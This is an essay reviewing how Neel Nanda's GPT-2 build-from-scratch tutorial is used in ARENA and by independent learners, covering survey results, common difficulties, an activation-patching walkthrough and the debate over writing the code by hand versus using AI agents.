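The best-documented use of Nanda's tutorial is in ARENA, the training programme whose GPT-2 exercise he now recommends ahead of his own videos. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, who wrote or assembled much of its curriculum, credits Nanda's open-source material and tutorial notebooks as the basis for several sections of the transformers chapter. He credits most of the opening chapter to MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *ARENA*, by a member of a study group that covered the curriculum, describes the whole programme as based on MLAB.

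McDougall doesn't list the sections that came from Nanda, but the anonymous study guide arena-in-12-weeks says that chapter 1.1, in which learners build GPT-2, is based on Nanda's video series. The code is consistent with that. The GPT-2 that LP adapted from ARENA's exercise has a separate output matrix and a bias of zeros, which Nanda's version has and OpenAI's lacks. This is weak evidence, though, because any program that loads its weights through Nanda's library would probably have both.

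In chapter 1.1, learners look at how text becomes tokens, write the model's components, and check them with OpenAI's weights. They then train a separate, smaller transformer, as arena-in-12-weeks' *Transformers from scratch* describes, and try different ways of sampling text from it. The study guide treats everything up to the working GPT-2 as core and the rest as stretch material, and says a pair of learners probably won't finish in one sitting.

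McDougall has explained how he turns a notebook into exercises, though his examples are three later sets rather than the GPT-2 exercise. He starts with working code, ideally in a Colab notebook. For a set on how GPT-2 Small works out who is receiving something in a sentence, he started from one of Nanda's demos. He then reproduces the main results himself, writing explanations between the code cells as he goes. For each of the three sets, he did most of this in one intense weekend.

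He then goes back through the notebook and plans the lesson from his experience of writing it. The theory he needed becomes the learning objectives, each key idea becomes its own exercise, and anything that held him up is likely to become a hint. In a notebook from Anthropic, for example, he found a useful calculation inside a plotting function, so he took it out and made students write it. He also wants each section to end with a plot or text from a model, which he thinks is more satisfying than passing a test.

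Nanda's notebook and template had already done much of this for GPT-2. McDougall's method depends on the author getting stuck in the same places as the students. An experienced Python programmer may not notice how much trouble the tools give a beginner, and several of the learners below struggled more with the tools than with transformers.

### What ARENA's surveys measured

ARENA surveyed the 26 people who completed its eighth course, in May and June 2026. Their average confidence that they could build a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 out of 10 before the course to 9.2 at the end, and 16 of them gave themselves a 10. One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like having "learned months of work in just a few hours".

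ARENA calls the transformer result one of its strongest, though that depends on the measure. The gain of 2.6 points is the smallest for any of the eight specific skills in the results, while confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose by 4.7 points. But participants rated themselves higher on transformers to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Their gain was about 76% of what they needed to reach a perfect 10, a larger share than for any of the other seven skills.

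The last survey came three weeks after the transformer lessons, so participants weren't just reporting how confident they felt after a good day. But the evidence is still limited to their confidence, because ARENA didn't ask them to build a transformer unaided at the end and had no comparison group. In its report on the previous course, ARENA calls self-assessment an imperfect way to measure improvement.

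The exercise's effect is also hard to separate from that of the support around it. Participants had lectures, a programming partner and teaching assistants, and they worked full-time in an office full of AI safety researchers. Someone using the notebook at home has none of this. One participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation, rather than learning much faster than they could have alone. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material by themselves.

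Participants in ARENA's eighth course estimated that the whole week on transformers and interpretability would have taken them 2.4 weeks to learn on their own, down from 3.2 weeks in the previous course and 3.5 in the one before. ARENA doesn't explain the fall. Better AI tutors could be part of the reason, but the latest group also included more people who had doctorates or were working towards them.

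Taking the ARENA course also doesn't mean that someone wrote every line. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, puts a working day there at 5.5 to 6.5 hours. The notebooks often contain more than anyone could do in that time, so ARENA advises people to skip some exercises or look at the solutions. Nanda guessed that implementing the transformer would take 10 to 20 hours. ARENA's participants had help, but many probably did less of the exercise than a determined person working alone would.

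None of the courses or learners described here cites a study comparing people who built GPT-2 with people who only read about it or watched a video. ARENA's use of the material shows that experienced teachers found it good enough to build a course on. Their endorsement isn't entirely independent, because by early 2026 McDougall and Nanda both worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Nanda was one of the course's guest speakers.

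### What happened to people working alone

One learner still had gaps after reading several explanations of transformers and watching a few videos. They filled many of them by watching Nanda's coding video and writing all the code along with it, which "took a while". In spring 2023 they wrote a long explanation that they later posted on LessWrong. They had found it especially hard to know which parts of the model can be understood separately and which only make sense together. They treated layer normalisation and the embedding as self-contained, but studied queries and keys as a pair.

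The explanation is mostly sound, but it gives GPT-2's maximum text length as 2,048 tokens rather than 1,024. The author also wasn't sure whether the model they had built was exactly GPT-2 Small. Writing the code evidently taught them more about how the calculation works than about the particular model.

*Transformer Lens* is an account by a programmer who came to the subject through a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, and had once built a simple image-recognition network. Its headings match the parts of ARENA's exercise, so the programmer probably used that version. They had little Python experience and chose to set up the software from an empty project, which took extra time. PyTorch and the einsum notation also slowed them down. Training went fairly smoothly once they noticed they had forgotten to clear the gradients, the same mistake Nanda made on camera. They published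 the finished code and concluded that any software engineer could do the exercise, preferably after a short PyTorch tutorial.

Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, had similar trouble with the notation. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but couldn't picture how the code was rearranging an array's axes, and most of the times they got stuck, this was the reason. They recommend practising with array shapes before starting the chapter. After the first two sets of exercises, they moved on to one about how models pack many features into few dimensions. They were also preparing an article about why GPT-2 keeps working when one of its attention heads is removed.

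To deal with shapes, LP wrote a notebook about them. It began as personal notes on ARENA's exercise and grew into a commented version of GPT-2, which LP last updated in January 2026. In one comment, LP notes that the code uses only as many rows of the position table as the text has tokens, so if the training data never includes a text of the maximum length, the last rows keep their random starting values. This is easy to miss in a learner's copy of GPT-2 because OpenAI's weights fill the whole table.

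Other evidence of use is weaker. One person following Nanda's 2025 guide in public notes used his original template for the GPT-2 step, even though the guide names ARENA's exercise, and set aside the mathematical framework by Elhage and colleagues as too complicated for now. Another, in *Project Sprint*, planned to write tests and build a transformer modeled on Nanda's or ARENA's version, but the plan isn't evidence that they did it. A forum post offers an analogy for transformers, in which people standing in a line ask questions of those behind them, and recommends it particularly to readers who have done Nanda's tutorial.

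Free notebooks also need upkeep. A reader reported dead links in Nanda's *Barebones Guide*, and Kaieda, who installed ARENA's exercises on their own computer, found that two packages needed for a later set were missing. Such problems can be worse for a newcomer than a hard exercise, because the lesson doesn't explain them.

These people all chose to write about their experience, and people who gave up after an hour rarely do. Their accounts can't show how many learners finish, or how the finishers would have done with a different tutorial. They are more useful for identifying what goes wrong, and they agree fairly well on that. The two people who described their difficulties with the exercise in most detail both had trouble with the array notation.

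### Starting without building the model

Nanda's own library makes it possible to skip the exercise. StefanHex, who was then in a training programme for alignment researchers, wrote a tutorial in the winter of 2022–23 that promises to get readers doing practical interpretability in one weekend. They load GPT-2 with TransformerLens and give it a text that introduces "Alex Hart" and then mentions "Alex" again. The model predicts "Hart". The experiment, called activation patching, then goes like this:

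1. Run the model on the same text with "Carroll" in place of "Hart", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original text, but replace the residual stream at the surname's position, partway through the model, with the saved one.
3. See whether the prediction changes.

It changes to "Carroll", so the residual stream at that position and layer must contain the information about the surname. StefanHex repeated this for every layer and position and found that the information moves to the last position mostly around layer 10.

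To do all this, a reader needs to know what an attention layer does but doesn't need to have written one. StefanHex explains the results using the fact that information can move only to later positions, and sends readers who don't know transformers to the relevant step of Nanda's guide or to other introductions. The weekend route therefore replaces the coding exercise with a shorter explanation, though it is unclear whether that explanation is enough.

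*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a project for BlueDot's course, recommends Nanda's videos, especially the first, but doesn't say whether its author rebuilt GPT-2. For the project, the author trained a one-layer transformer to take eight digits from 0 to 3, reverse their order and add 1 to each, with 3 becoming 0. The model got every test sequence right. Each output position attended mainly to the matching input digit, and disabling either the attention head or the MLP reduced accuracy to below 30%, not far from guessing.

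The author concluded that the task needs both parts, with attention doing the reversal and the MLP the addition. The results show that this trained model uses both, but not that the task requires both. Adding 1 here only replaces each digit with another, which an attention head's value and output matrices can in principle do while copying the digit across. In the author's own example, the model gave the right answer at the first output position a probability of over 99% before the MLP had added anything. Someone who had written the code for those two matrices might have suspected this sooner, though many people who have written it would miss it too.

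### Whether to write the code by hand

An AI agent can now complete the template in minutes. This is only a limited objection to the exercise, because the finished code was never useful in itself, but it does make a completed template weaker evidence of understanding. If an agent wrote the code, all the values can match even if the learner understood nothing.

Stanford's course on building language models bans students from using AI to write any part of an assignment, including through autocomplete. They may still ask an AI high-level conceptual questions or look up how a function works. The first assignment is in some ways harder than Nanda's exercise, since students also write the tokenizer and the training algorithm and get no outline to fill in. In the handout, the course staff acknowledge that AI can do many parts of the assignments by itself, and say this makes it harder for students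 to engage deeply with the material (CS336, 2026). Previous students had told the staff that turning autocomplete off made deep engagement easier. This is the students' own account rather than a comparison of their results, but it comes from a course where everyone had a strong temptation to use AI.

Nanda is more enthusiastic about AI in his 2025 guide. He thinks learners who don't use language models regularly are missing out on a lot, and suggests using them to fill gaps in background knowledge such as PyTorch. He also suggests putting a survey of the field in a model's context, explaining each interpretability technique to the model, and revising the explanation until it is right. Because models tend to flatter, he advises presenting the explanation as someone else's and asking for help criticising it. He still wants people to know the core techniques well enough to code them on a small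 model like GPT-2 Small.

The two positions are compatible if the learner writes the code and uses the AI for explanations. Kaieda roughly did this, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code open beside the exercises. Kaieda asked it why a solution was correct when ARENA's hints didn't make that clear, and used it to set up experiments on questions the exercises didn't cover. Kaieda's employer resells Claude, which is a reason to discount the praise a little, but the complaint about hints is plausible because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing why.

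*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* makes a broader case against notebook exercises. It argues that new researchers mostly lack practice in deciding what to try and running their own projects, and that exercises with known answers and ready-made tests make those decisions for them. It proposes replacing ARENA's taught weeks with four one-week research projects and having applicants learn the notebook material beforehand. The author also doubts that people need to complete a notebook to benefit from it, because they had only skimmed several notebooks and could still help ARENA students with them.

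A former participant, sturb, agreed in the comments that solving the exercises hadn't carried over much to their research, and thought that coding agents now make it fairly safe to ignore many of the details. But sturb counted learning how transformers work among the few parts of the course that matter much more than the rest. JamesH, who helps run ARENA, expected research projects to be more effective for people who had already learned the material, but he worried that few would learn it, since people generally struggle to work through it alone. He and the proposal's author agreed that nobody has a good measurement of what participants would have achieved otherwise.

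The critics are probably right that a GPT-2 exercise doesn't teach research. Nanda doesn't claim it does, and his advice to move on to small projects after a month at most is close to theirs. Their case for dropping this exercise is weaker, because it takes only a day or two and someone who lets an agent write their experiments still has to notice silent mistakes, such as a missing division in the attention scores.

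Changes in the field may matter more in the long run. Nanda wrote the tutorial when many researchers hoped to fully reverse-engineer models. In 2025 he described that goal as one agenda among several, and his list of essential techniques included linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. He also thinks it is enough to know how to use a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating the features mixed together in activations, without knowing how to train one. By its eighth course, ARENA had added lessons on probes and on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. One participant asked whether ARENA should cut back on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting.

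These newer methods require less knowledge of the architecture than tracing a circuit. To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token position and know what information could have reached that point, but rarely needs to think about the query and key matrices of a single head. For that, Nanda's first video and an afternoon with TransformerLens may be enough. The full exercise still helps with activation patching, which is also on his 2025 list, especially when the researcher wants to know which head moved the information and how.
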